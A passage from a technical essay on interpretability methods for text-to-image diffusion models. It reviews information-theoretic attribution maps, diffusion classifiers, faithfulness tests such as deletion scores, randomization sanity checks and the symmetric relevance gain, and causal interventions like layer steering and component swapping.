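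This version is less noisy and never negative, but it matches the first one only on average over many pictures and prompts. Suppose the true noise at a pixel is 1.0 and the network estimates 0.7 without the prompt. A prompt that moves the estimate to 0.9 reduces the error, and one that moves it to 0.5 increases it. The first formula's integrand is 0.08 for the helpful prompt and −0.16 for the harmful one, while the second formula's is 0.04 for both. A bright area in the published maps therefore means that the prompt changed the estimate there, whether the change reduced the error or increased it.

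To map a single word, Kong and colleagues compare the full prompt with the same prompt minus that word. For a picture whose caption also mentions a turboprop, this comparison assigns almost no information to the word "airplane", because "turboprop" already implies an airplane. When they instead compare a prompt containing only "airplane" with no prompt, the map highlights the plane.

### How these maps compare with attention

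Kong and colleagues tested both kinds of map on 6,927 combinations of a photograph, its caption and an object named in the caption. With 100 noise levels, DAAM's attention maps had an average intersection over union of 34.9% with the labelled objects, compared with 33.2% for the information maps and 14.9% for marking the whole picture. The information maps scored slightly lower because they tend to pick out distinctive details, such as an elephant's eyes, ears and tusks, but this doesn't make them less faithful.

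A combined method reached 42.7%, but it still uses attention weights. It seems to adopt only the procedure for adding noise, which treats each noise level separately instead of following one generation from step to step.

Kong and colleagues prefer the information maps for adjectives, adverbs and verbs, but they judged these maps by eye. The maps that looked good for such words were computed without accounting for the rest of the caption. When the researchers accounted for it, most abstract words carried almost no information.

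They then ran photographs backwards through a deterministic sampler to get the matching noise, and generated them again with one word removed from the prompt. With the full prompt, this procedure almost always recovers the original photograph. For a photograph of a woman in a hospital, leaving out "bed" had no effect, presumably because the rest of the prompt already suggested a bed. The information score for "bed" was correctly low, whereas an attention map can highlight an object even if removing its word changes nothing.

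Over 100 photographs, Kong and colleagues found these correlations between a word's score and how much the picture changed without it:

| Score | Whole pictures | Pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.24 | 0.21 |

They call information "a much better predictor" for whole pictures, which seems too strong. Their table gives error margins of about 0.01, but the usual sampling error for a correlation over 100 photographs is about 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance. Both correlations are also weak. The more useful finding is that words with little information generally had little effect. Words with a lot of information sometimes changed the whole picture, because a small difference at an early step can spread. In those cases, neither map predicted where the changes would be.

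### Splitting the information between two words

The words "turboprop" and "airplane" overlap in meaning, which a map for one word at a time can't show. *DiffusionPID* (Dewan, Zawar et al., 2024) divides what two words reveal about a pixel into redundant information, which either word provides alone; unique information, which only one of them provides; and synergistic information, which only the combination provides. An example of synergy is "he swung a baseball bat", where "baseball" and "bat" together indicate that the bat isn't an animal.

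Let i₁ and i₂ be the information in each word and i₁₂ the information in both together. Let h₁ and h₂ be the words' rarities, −log p(word), which Dewan and colleagues get from BERT, a language model. The parts are

- redundant: r = min(h₁, h₂) − min(h₁ − i₁, h₂ − i₂)
- unique: u₁ = i₁ − r and u₂ = i₂ − r
- synergistic: s = i₁₂ − r − u₁ − u₂

In one experiment, they looked for gender bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated pictures for 188 occupations, each with "male" and with "female", and measured the redundancy between the gender and the occupation on a scale from 0 to 1. For "doctor", it was 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female". For "babysitter", it was 0.240 with "male" and 0.531 with "female". They conclude that the model associates doctors with men and babysitters with women.

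The conclusion is plausible, but the formula may not measure overlap. Kong and colleagues' colour scale ends at 0.15 bits per pixel, and the rarities of two words will usually differ by much more than that. The more common word then supplies both minima, so r equals that word's own information. Take a pixel where "cat" carries 0.03, "elephant" 0.08 and both together 0.10, and suppose their rarities are 5 and 7, in either order:

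| More common word, according to BERT | Redundant | Unique to "cat" | Unique to "elephant" | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.03 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "elephant" | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.07 |

The diffusion model is the same in both rows. If Dewan and colleagues applied the formula as printed, many of their redundancy maps would show only the information in the more common word. The gender scores average the errors over all pixels, so they would have the same problem.

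The method also treats Kong and colleagues' two formulas as equal for a single picture, although the derivation in the appendix to *DiffusionPID* shows only that they are equal on average.

### Choosing a label by its error

With a diffusion classifier, the denoising error decides something. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turn an image generator into a classifier without further training:

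1. Add random noise to the picture at a random noise level.
2. Have the network estimate the noise once for each candidate label, using the label as the prompt.
3. Record the squared error for each label.
4. Repeat with new noise, and choose the label with the lowest average error.

The method has to test every label with the same noise. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, the error varied widely from one noise draw to the next, but the difference in error between the labels "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" was much more stable. The method is slow, even with a shortcut that drops unlikely labels early. One picture took 18 seconds on a dataset of pet breeds and about 1,000 seconds on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels.

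Here there is a real decision with a real score. If the classifier prefers label A to label B, pixel j's share of that preference is the average of

(ε − ε̂(x_t, B))_j² − (ε − ε̂(x_t, A))_j²

These shares add up exactly to the difference between the two scores, even if the network is a poor denoiser, because the classifier uses the error itself and not the probability that the error approximates. Making the map doesn't require choosing regions, masks, replacement values or a similarity function. The formula also includes both the outcome and the alternative.

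The classifier's designer has to decide how much each noise level counts. Li and colleagues weight all levels equally, although levels near t = 500 worked best when only one was used. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) learns the weights from data. Each set of weights defines a different classifier, so the map must use the same weights as the classifier.

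Kong and colleagues used their second formula to match pictures to captions, choosing the caption that changed the noise estimate most. On a test of relations between objects, where guessing gives 50%, this was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 50.0% for an earlier method based on the error. The result is surprising because the second formula never uses the true noise. The wrong captions had their words in a different order, so perhaps natural-sounding captions change the estimate more, whatever the picture shows.

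### What biases the choice

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP with the same text encoder.

In the main test, each picture showed two objects, such as an orange carrot and a purple eggplant. The classifier had to choose "an orange carrot and another object" over prompts such as "a purple carrot and another object". The researchers used 1,500 pictures with natural colours and 669 with unnatural ones, such as purple bananas. They added 600 pictures for each of five other attributes: characteristic parts, material or texture, shape, size and temperature. For the unnatural colours and the five other attributes, an image generator made each object separately and a program then paired them.

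The table shows how often, in percent, each model chose the right attribute and how often it chose the attribute of the other object (the distractor).

| Attribute | Diffusion, right | Diffusion, distractor's | OpenCLIP, right | OpenCLIP, distractor's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colour | 21.2 | 64.0 | 11.2 | 86.7 |
| Unnatural colour | 61.5 | 33.9 | 61.9 | 36.1 |
| Parts | 11.2 | 16.0 | 9.5 | 60.2 |
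| Material or texture | 7.9 | 15.6 | 25.9 | 44.5 |
| Shape | 55.4 | 44.6 | 38.2 | 61.9 |
| Size | 53.3 | 46.7 | 33.8 | 66.2 |
| Temperature | 48.7 | 51.3 | 25.8 | 74.2 |

With natural colours, the diffusion classifier usually gave the carrot the eggplant's colour, though less often than OpenCLIP did. Fathi and colleagues state that it also chose correctly more often for all five additional attributes, but their figures for material contradict this. For size and temperature, the two diffusion figures add up to 100 and are close to 50, so the classifier may have been little better than guessing.

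To find the cause, the researchers made error maps, which do not divide the score exactly. They ran one denoising step with a given prompt, decoded the result into pixels and subtracted the original picture. Whether the prompt described the carrot as orange, purple or green, the difference lay mainly on the eggplant when the picture had natural colours. It lay mainly on the carrot when the picture's colours were unnatural. Fathi and colleagues' explanation is that the word "carrot" already accounts for the orange, which leaves the eggplant as the main mismatch.

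These maps can't show why "purple" beat "orange", because they include any error that is the same for both prompts, and that error cancels when the classifier compares the two. Subtracting one prompt's squared errors from the other's, pixel by pixel, would have shown this directly.

In DAAM-style attention maps of the same images, by contrast, the attention for "carrot" went to whichever object matched the colour in the prompt, so for "a purple carrot" it went to the eggplant. This pattern barely differed between natural and unnatural colours, yet the share of right answers rose from 21% to 62%, so attention to colour can't explain the improvement by itself. The error maps did change between the two sets, which makes them the better clue to the cause here.

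In scenes with one large object, the diffusion classifier was right 95.3% of the time when the wrong prompt misnamed that object, but only 58.5% when it misnamed a smaller one. OpenCLIP fell from 99.7% to 76.8%. Fathi and colleagues attribute the diffusion classifier's larger drop to adding up the error over all pixels. Suppose a small object covers 5% of the picture and favours the right label by 0.10 per pixel, while the rest favours the wrong label by 0.006 per pixel. Weighted by area, the object contributes 0.0050 and the rest 0.0057, so the wrong label wins. An exact map would show the object as the brightest spot, but the decision would depend on the faint area around it.

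Changing the background's texture lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 91.4% to 72.4%, while OpenCLIP's fell by about 7 points. A background generated to suit the object's name raised the diffusion classifier's accuracy to 97.0%. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same kinds of bias in a smaller test, though it classified only 42.1% of the unaltered pictures correctly.

### The evidence and the computation

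An exact division shows where a label improved the noise estimate, but not how the network used the label to improve it. In the meadow image, suppose the network recognizes the horse only by the grass around it. The label "horse" then helps it predict the noise on the horse, so the horse is bright in the map and the grass is dark, even though blanking out the grass would remove that improvement. Another network that recognized the horse by its legs could have the same map.

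A classifier's decision also differs from the one a model makes during generation. The classifier tests which label best fits a finished picture. During generation there is no finished picture yet, and no known noise to compare the estimate with, so there is no denoising error to map. We could add noise to the finished picture of the singing doctor and compare "a male doctor" with "a female doctor". The map would probably highlight the face. It would explain how the model recognizes a man, but not why this seed produced one.

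Fathi and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of decision may fail in similar ways. When they asked for "a square table and another object" in a scene with a table and a round clock, the full denoising process gave the clock squared shapes and left the table nearly unchanged. Without the word "square", the clock stayed round. They present this one scene as an illustration and leave a systematic study to future work.

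Kong and colleagues' second formula can be applied during generation because it needs only the estimates with and without the prompt. At a step where the doctor's gender is still undecided, comparing the estimates for "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" would show where the two prompts affect the picture differently. But the values would no longer add up to the score of any decision.

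## Testing a map with deletion scores and controls

If a map's values should add up to a known score, anyone can check the sum. Most maps of image generators can't be checked this way, so researchers usually use the deletion and insertion tests. A good result shows that the map's ranking predicts how much the output changes, given one way of filling the gaps and one way of comparing outputs. If the ranking does no better than a random one, the map doesn't identify the parts that mattered under those conditions. A good result may mean that the map does identify them, or only that it was made using the same method as the test.

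### When the test repeats the map's own measurement

A deletion test that uses the same replacement value and similarity function as a masking map nearly repeats the measurement that produced the map. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) explains that, for language models, Value Zeroing should in theory set the upper limit on any deletion test that measures the change in the model's prediction, because the method itself sets features to zero and measures that change. The study instead measures how often the predicted class flips, which may reduce this advantage.

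Other methods tune their maps to the test directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes the areas under the two curves and evaluates the resulting maps with two kinds of replacement. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements, and adds measures outside its training objective to show that the gains aren't a product of it. *MambaLIFT* (2026) fixes its settings on separate images, names mean colour as the main replacement in advance, and then repeats the test with blur on the same maps. Repeating the test this way takes little extra work and would suit diffusion maps too.

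### The symmetric relevance gain

The replacement can also reverse a comparison between methods that use no masks. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) ranked three ways of tracing a classifier's score back to the pixels: plain gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

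| Replacement | Removed first | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content from training images | Highest-ranked parts | Integrated gradients | LRP | Plain gradients |
| Content from training images | Lowest-ranked parts | LRP | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
| Filling by a diffusion model | Highest-ranked parts | LRP | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
| Filling by a diffusion model | Lowest-ranked parts | Integrated gradients | LRP | Plain gradients |

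Integrated gradients ranks first in two of the tests and last in the other two, so both supporters and critics of the method could pick a test that favors their view.

Blücher and colleagues propose combining the two orders of removal into the symmetric relevance gain:

gain = (area when the lowest-ranked parts go first) − (area when the highest-ranked parts go first)

Deleting unimportant parts should change the output little, and deleting important parts should change it a lot, so a good map has a large gain. In the meadow example, the grass-first map has areas of 0.74 and 0.34, so its gain is 0.40. The horse-first map has a gain of −0.40.

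The gain is steadier because a harsh replacement lowers both areas and a mild one raises both. Suppose a map has areas of 0.50 and 0.20 with black patches, and 0.85 and 0.55 with blurred ones (invented numbers). Judged by the deletion area alone, the map looks much worse under blur, but the gain is 0.30 both times. A random ranking has an average gain of zero whatever the replacement, because the two orders are then equivalent.

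Real curves don't shift so neatly. Under a mild replacement, removing unimportant parts barely changes the output, so that curve can't separate good maps from mediocre ones. Under a harsh replacement, the output collapses almost at once, whichever important parts are removed first. Blücher and colleagues found that replacements that make one removal order more useful make the other less useful. They report that the combined measure ranked methods consistently across 40 ways of removing parts.

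They also measured how harsh each choice was by removing random parts of the image and tracking the probability of the original class. The area under the resulting probability curve varied most with the replacement (an interquartile range of 0.188), followed by the number of regions (0.074), the model (0.055) and the shape of the regions (0.037). One version of the ResNet-50 classifier stayed confident even with most of the image covered in flat patches, because it had learned to ignore them during training, while another version with the same architecture lost confidence. A replacement that is mild for one diffusion model may therefore be harsh for another.

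The formula varies slightly between papers. *LibraGrad* (2024) averages the first area with 100 minus the second, which produces the same ranking. With a single replacement value, the gain equals the insertion area minus the deletion area, the form *READ* (2026) uses. This form fails when the two tests use different replacement values, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' original version, because a random ranking then no longer averages zero. For a distance such as FID, the gain is the deletion area minus the insertion area. On Park and colleagues' areas, this gives 0.21 for DF-RISE, 0.15 for DF-CAM, 0.01 for the random ranking and −0.10 for LIME, assuming that both of their tests filled gaps in the same way.

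A high gain can't make up for a target or similarity function that doesn't match the question.

### Realistic filling: the FUD test

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, designed a test, FUD, to avoid the unnatural inputs and misleading colours that come with black patches. It works as follows:

1. Keep the pixels that the map ranks highest and replace the rest with noise.
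2. Use a diffusion model to turn the noise into realistic content over many small updates, holding the kept pixels fixed.
3. After roughly the first 5% of the updates, also push the filling away from the class that the classifier predicted, so that it adds no new evidence for that class.
4. Record the classifier's confidence, keep fewer pixels, and repeat.

Researchers scored eleven attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two classifiers. They used a separate detector to distinguish the test images from real ones, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also measured how steadily the classifiers' confidence fell as pixels were removed, where a score of 1 means it fell at every step.

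| Measure | Classifier | Deletion and insertion | FUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's success | ResNet-50 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Detector's success | ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Steadiness, integrated gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Steadiness, integrated gradients | ViT-B/16 | 0.46 | 0.78 |

FUD's images are clearly more realistic, though the detector still does better than chance. The smoother curves are harder to interpret. The more pixels FUD fills, the further it can move the image away from the predicted class, so confidence might fall steadily under any ranking. Running FUD on a random ranking would show how much of the smoothness comes from this effect.

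Zhu and colleagues also report that FUD's images match the originals much more closely, at 25.2 decibels against 10.5 for deletion and insertion. They count this as an advantage, but such a close match could mean that the filling has restored some of what the test was supposed to remove. None of these figures shows that FUD picks the more faithful of two maps, which would require a test where the experimenters already know what evidence the classifier uses.

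FUD tests in only one direction because Zhu and colleagues found that the push could act like an adversarial attack when only unimportant pixels remain. FUD therefore can't provide both halves of a symmetric gain. For an image generator, the push would also need a classifier for the named decision, such as horse or dog, and each filling takes a few seconds, not counting the time to run the generator being explained.

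*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also fills gaps with a diffusion model, and uses random pixel selection to estimate how much of the damage comes from unnatural inputs. Established methods beat this random baseline by a wider margin than in older tests, and the ranking of methods changed considerably for convolutional classifiers. In a preference study, people chose which of two maps better fitted the picture and the classification, but this again measures plausibility.

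### A benchmark for models that outline objects

A segmentation model, like an image generator, produces output for each location in an image. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, reduce this output to the average class probability inside the object's outline. They then replace the top-ranked 20% of pixels inside the outline with a mean value and measure how much this probability drops, and do the same for pixels outside it. They also measure running time and how stable the map is when the picture changes slightly, for example in brightness.

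Sakib and colleagues compared two gradient maps, a map made by masking the cells of a 14-by-14 grid, and DEA, their own mixture of gradients and masking. On the deletion test, DEA beat the elementwise gradient map, the better-known of its components, in all 11 runs on one dataset and all 6 on another. But DEA had an advantage on this test, because its masking component measures the drop in the same score that the test uses. The map made by masking alone did best. The runs also share pictures and models, and the researchers ran no formal significance tests.

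The insertion results point the other way:

| Map | Insertion gain, SBD dataset | Insertion gain, Pascal VOC dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled gradients | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Elementwise gradients | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| DEA | 0.114 | 0.074 |
| Grid masking | 0.097 | 0.031 |

Grid masking scores best on deletion and worst on insertion in both datasets, although the insertion gains for the gradient maps vary a lot between runs. Sakib and colleagues think insertion favours broader maps, and they advise against ranking methods by it alone.

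Their benchmark treats a large drop from masking pixels outside the object as a fault, which they call leakage. That rule would penalize the correct map of the meadow. Measuring the effect outside the object is useful for attribution maps of diffusion models, but the result describes the model and shouldn't count against the map.

### Randomizing the weights

Chaszczewicz recounts an experiment with randomized classifiers from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The researchers randomized the weights of the classifier Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, and these networks memorized over 95% of the training set.

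Only plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the backward pass, gave nearly the same map at every stage. Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the outline survives because this method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the picture shows through even when the gradient is random. They also showed that a single layer of random filters can produce maps that look like edge drawings.

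The result of a randomization test depends on the measure used to compare the maps. Grad-CAM passed, yet by SSIM its maps for Inception v3 stayed among the most similar to the originals. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out of its test because such scores can stay misleadingly high. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a model's built-in map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomization, but the rank correlation between their patches was slightly negative, and their top 10% overlapped by only 0.109, against 0.10 expected by chance. RISE maps also kept a cosine similarity near 1 while their rankings deteriorated. Smooth maps with no negative values have high cosine similarity almost regardless of content, so ranks and overlap are better measures for masking maps.

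In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the test's result also depends on the task. If a picture contains one digit on a blank background, a map from a random network may highlight the digit, and so may a correct map from a trained one, so their similarity can't be used to judge the method. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. They showed examples instead of measuring similarity over many pictures, but their argument still holds. They conclude that the test, even when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between the methods in use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*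 (2026) likewise calls such checks necessary but not sufficient.

Whether a method passes also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied four methods to three detectors and scored by eye how much the maps for 15 pictures changed when the detectors were randomized. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5, but the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1. The randomized Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM, even though the pattern had moved across the image. Passing on one architecture therefore doesn't show that a method will pass on another, and passing on a classifier is even weaker evidence that it will pass on a diffusion model.

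### Running the weight test on a diffusion model

A brief search found no published run of this test on a diffusion model, though one may exist. For a masking map of one denoising step, it could go like this:

1. Generate a picture with the trained model and save the latent at the chosen step.
2. Make two maps from that latent with different random masks. The rank correlation between them is the ceiling, the most agreement that this number of masks allows.
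3. Shuffle the trained weights within each layer of the denoising network, starting at the output and working back. Leave the text encoder and the image decoder alone.
4. At each stage, make a new map from the saved latent, with new masks.
5. Compare the new map with the original by rank correlation and by the overlap of their top 10% of regions.

The test uses the saved latent because a random network can't generate a horse. If the network generated its own latents, the maps would differ because the inputs differed. Shuffling the weights is safer than reinitializing them, because some diffusion networks begin training with a final layer of zeros and would return zero for every input. New masks are necessary because RISE's formula divides by the expected number of times a region stays visible, not the actual number. A region that one set of masks happens to keep more often looks brighter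 in every map made with that set.

If the ceiling is 0.85, a correlation of 0.80 after full randomization means the map hardly depends on what the network learned, while a correlation of 0.05 is a pass. If the ceiling is only 0.10, almost any result looks like a pass, because the map was mostly chance even before randomization.

The target has to make sense for a random network. A classifier's preference for "horse" over "dog" in the finished picture doesn't, because the picture would be noise. The map would change completely and pass the test without proving anything. The noise estimate or the implied clean image at a single step is a better target. Even then, skip connections can carry much of the input past the random layers, so the network may act like the do-nothing network and produce a similar map.

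A test that follows Yona and Greenfeld should use a scene with two conspicuous objects and a target that concerns only one of them. Shuffling only the cross-attention layers would test whether the map depends on how the model processes the prompt. The shuffled-label test would require training a second model on mismatched captions, which is realistic only for small models.

### Three cheaper controls

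**A random map.** *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds a random ranking to its deletion tests and finds that isolating pixels lowers a classifier's score beyond the effect of losing the information in the deleted pixels. Shuffling the real map's scores among its regions gives a random map that deletes pieces of the same size and shape. If the real map were uninformative, its gain would exceed the gains of all 99 shuffled versions only about once in 100 attempts.

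**An edge detector** is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks much like some attribution maps. For a diffusion model, one would run it on the implied clean image, average the output within each region, rank the regions by that average, and apply the same deletion test. An attribution map that scores no better may be highlighting only the parts of the image with many edges.

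Pictures can differ even when nothing is masked. To measure this variation, a tester can finish the picture 20 times from the saved latent, using a random sampler and fresh noise each time, and compare the results with the original. The tester then repeats this with each region masked. In an invented example, the average similarity is 0.80 with nothing masked, 0.78 with the sky masked and 0.55 with the grass masked, and single results have a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard error of the difference between two averages is then about 0.02, so the sky's drop of 0.02 could easily be chance, but the grass's drop of 0.25 is too large for that.

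A deterministic sampler returns the same picture every time, so even a trivial effect of the mask would look real. The unmasked runs can instead use a latent with random noise spread over all of it, equal in total size to the change the mask makes. If this noise changes the picture as much as masking the grass does, masking the grass has no special effect.

### Twenty-seven maps of one picture

These controls test one map at a time, but it is also worth checking whether the map holds up under other reasonable choices. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly innocent settings can change an evaluation's outcome enough to allow deliberate manipulation. It recommends ranking methods across many settings, an approach that also works for a single picture.

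Take the meadow, with the question "why a horse and not a dog?", and make three choices in three ways:

- Segmentation: an 8-by-8 grid, superpixels, or object outlines with grid cells for the rest.
- Replacement in the clean estimate: blur, mean colour, or generated content.
- Similarity function: the horse-minus-dog score from one classifier, from a second classifier, or from CLIP.

All three functions are ways to answer the same question. They can share saved outputs, so the 27 combinations need only nine sets of runs. With 500 masks per set and 20 steps left to run in each generation, the nine sets take 4,500 partial generations, or 90,000 passes through the network.

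To compare the maps, average each one over the same 64 grid cells and rank the cells. For n cells without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a cell's two ranks. For the four meadow regions, swapping the grass and the fence gives Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.80, and reversing the whole order gives −1. Tied cells, which are common with large regions, take the average of their ranks, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the ranks.

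The 27 maps form 351 pairs. The useful ones are the 81 that differ in a single choice, 27 for each choice. Here are invented averages for three pictures:

| What differs within the pair | Picture A | Picture B | Picture C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Replacement | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Similarity function | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Only the random masks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

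For picture A, the choices hardly matter, since every value is close to what new masks alone would give. For picture C, changing only the masks makes the maps disagree about as much as changing the choices does, so the analyst needs more masks before concluding anything about the choices.

For picture B, the problem is the choice of replacement. Suppose its average of 0.29 comes from 0.85 between blur and mean colour, 0.03 between blur and generated content, and −0.01 between mean colour and generated content. The 18 maps made with blur or mean colour rank the grass first, and the 9 made with generated content rank the fence first. The generator may have hidden a real dependence on the grass by drawing new grass, or the network may react to any large smooth patch, in which case the majority is wrong. Asking the generator for sand instead of grass, and blurring an equally large patch elsewhere,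 would help distinguish these explanations.

Low agreement between segmentations usually means that some regions combine things with different effects, and splitting the largest bright region is a good first check. Low agreement between similarity functions suggests that they measure different outcomes. For instance, CLIP might respond to the meadow itself when it compares the picture with the word "horse". The averages can also hide a conflict in a single combination, so the analyst should list the top region of each of the 27 maps.

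### A stable map can still be wrong

An edge detector would do extremely well on the 27-map check. It uses no replacement value and no similarity function, so its 9 maps for each segmentation would be identical, and the three segmentations would differ only in how they average the edges. But it would fail the weight test, because it would give the same map for a trained network, a random one, or none at all.

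Choosing the most stable method can mean choosing a less faithful one. In Sakib and colleagues' benchmark of four methods, the elementwise gradient map was the most stable and the grid-masking map the least, but removing the pixels identified by the grid-masking map lowered the model's confidence the most. Part of that advantage comes from the similarity between the masking method and the test. Even so, the gradient map's stability is not evidence that it is right.

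Disagreement among the 27 maps is therefore more informative than agreement. If the grass ranks first when regions are blurred but last when they are replaced with generated content, the claim that the model relied on the grass isn't yet justified. If the grass ranks first in all 27 maps, its rank doesn't depend on these particular choices, but the maps could still all be wrong for the same reason. For example, the classifier and the CLIP model might both mistake a brown dog for a horse.

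## Intervening on the model to check what a map says

If the grass in the meadow image led the model to draw a horse rather than a dog, then turning the grass into sand at that step should often produce a dog, while turning the blue sky grey should still produce a horse. Anyone with the model can write down both predictions, make each change with the same seed, and check the images. This test provides stronger evidence than agreement among 27 maps, because the predictions can fail even when every map agrees.

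A masking map is made by changing the input, so the check should use a change that wasn't used to make the map, such as new content in a region or an edit inside the network.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A part is necessary for an outcome if removing it prevents the outcome. It is sufficient if copying it into another run produces the outcome there.

One necessity test uses prompts that make a model reproduce a memorized picture from its training data. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes a method that finds tokens in such a prompt with unusually high cross-attention and scales down their attention scores. The model then copies less but still follows the prompt. The attention map showed which scores to reduce, and reducing them had the predicted effect.

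On sufficiency, *Patch Explorer* (2025) presents a tool for editing individual attention heads during generation. Users can add a unicorn's horn to a horse by intervening on heads that capture the horn.

Neither property implies the other. The decoder that turns latents into pixels is necessary for every picture of a horse, but it doesn't explain why a given picture shows a horse.

### Removing one word

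Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, apply a necessity test to the words of a prompt. They record Stable Diffusion's cross-attention and use it to map where each word contributed. Then they remove a single word and regenerate the picture with the same seed. They also give each attention head a "spike score", which measures how much the head's distribution of token contributions changed between the two runs.

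The two pictures are good evidence of the word's effect. If the horse disappears when "horse" is removed from the prompt, then the horse depended on that word, at least for that seed. The evidence about the heads is weaker, because the spike score measures a change inside a head rather than the head's effect on the picture.

If a head gives "horse" 0.6 of its attention, "meadow" 0.3 and "a" 0.1, removing "horse" might change the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, because the weights must still sum to one. The total weight that moved is 0.6, the same amount the head first gave "horse". A score based on this kind of shift would therefore largely repeat the attention map. Switching off the high-scoring heads while leaving "horse" in the prompt would show whether the picture depended on them.

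### Finding the layers that settle an open choice

When the prompt "a photo of a person" produces a picture of a man, removing a word from the prompt can't explain why. Zaleska and colleagues look for the explanation in the network's layers. They label the finished pictures and train a probe for each layer, a simple linear classifier that predicts the label from that layer's activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probes predict gender better from activations just after the self-attention layers, where image positions exchange information, than from those just after the cross-attention layers.

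A probe shows only that a layer contains the information. To test whether the layers affect the choice, Zaleska and colleagues steer them:

H′ = H + α·s

H is the layer's activation, s is the direction in which the probe separates the options, and α sets the strength. The paper also tests fine-tuning the selected layers instead. The table gives the distance between the mix of people in the generated pictures and a reference mix, where 0 is a perfect match.

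| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

If the reference for gender is an even split, 0.564 corresponds to about 90% of one gender and 0.085 to about 56%. Steering works much better after self-attention for all three attributes, and Zaleska and colleagues conclude that the model makes such choices in these layers. However, fine-tuning cross-attention works better than fine-tuning self-attention for age and race. Fine-tuning changed little in either case, so this is weak counterevidence, but it shows that the ranking of layers can depend on the intervention.

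They also steered 100 pictures of "a photo of the USA president" towards Barack Obama in SDXL, which has 70 self-attention layers:

| Layers steered | Success | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

The evidence that the method found the right layers is the 32-point gap between its 83% and the 51% for random layers, not the 83% alone. The table has no row for unsteered pictures, and this prompt sometimes produces Obama without steering, so some of the 51% may not come from steering. According to the caption, the selected layers have the highest similarity to the original, but the random layers score higher, probably because they changed fewer pictures.

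Zaleska and colleagues also argue that the model decides an attribute differently when the prompt leaves it open than when the prompt specifies it. They trained another probe to distinguish activations for "a photo of a man" from activations for men generated from prompts that didn't specify gender. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet steering directions learned from neutral prompts and from explicit ones reduced gender bias about equally well (0.089 and 0.087). A probe can evidently detect a difference that has little effect on the outcome.

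### Swapping components between two pictures

Steering adds a vector that the network might never produce by itself. A swap uses values that the network did produce, in another run. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* reports such a test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using DAO, the system that answers questions about a picture from the model's activations. The procedure has four steps:

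1. Generate two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one attribute, such as a red door and a blue door.
2. Give DAO the activations from step 6 of 28, and record how much more probable it makes the answer "red" than the answer "blue".
3. Score each of 1,375 components by how much it contributes to that difference. The components include attention heads and small networks called MLPs, which process each position separately.
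4. Generate one of the pictures again, replacing the outputs of the top-scoring components with those from the other run at every denoising step.

Step 3 uses attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a swap without performing it:

score = (output in run A − output in run B) · gradient

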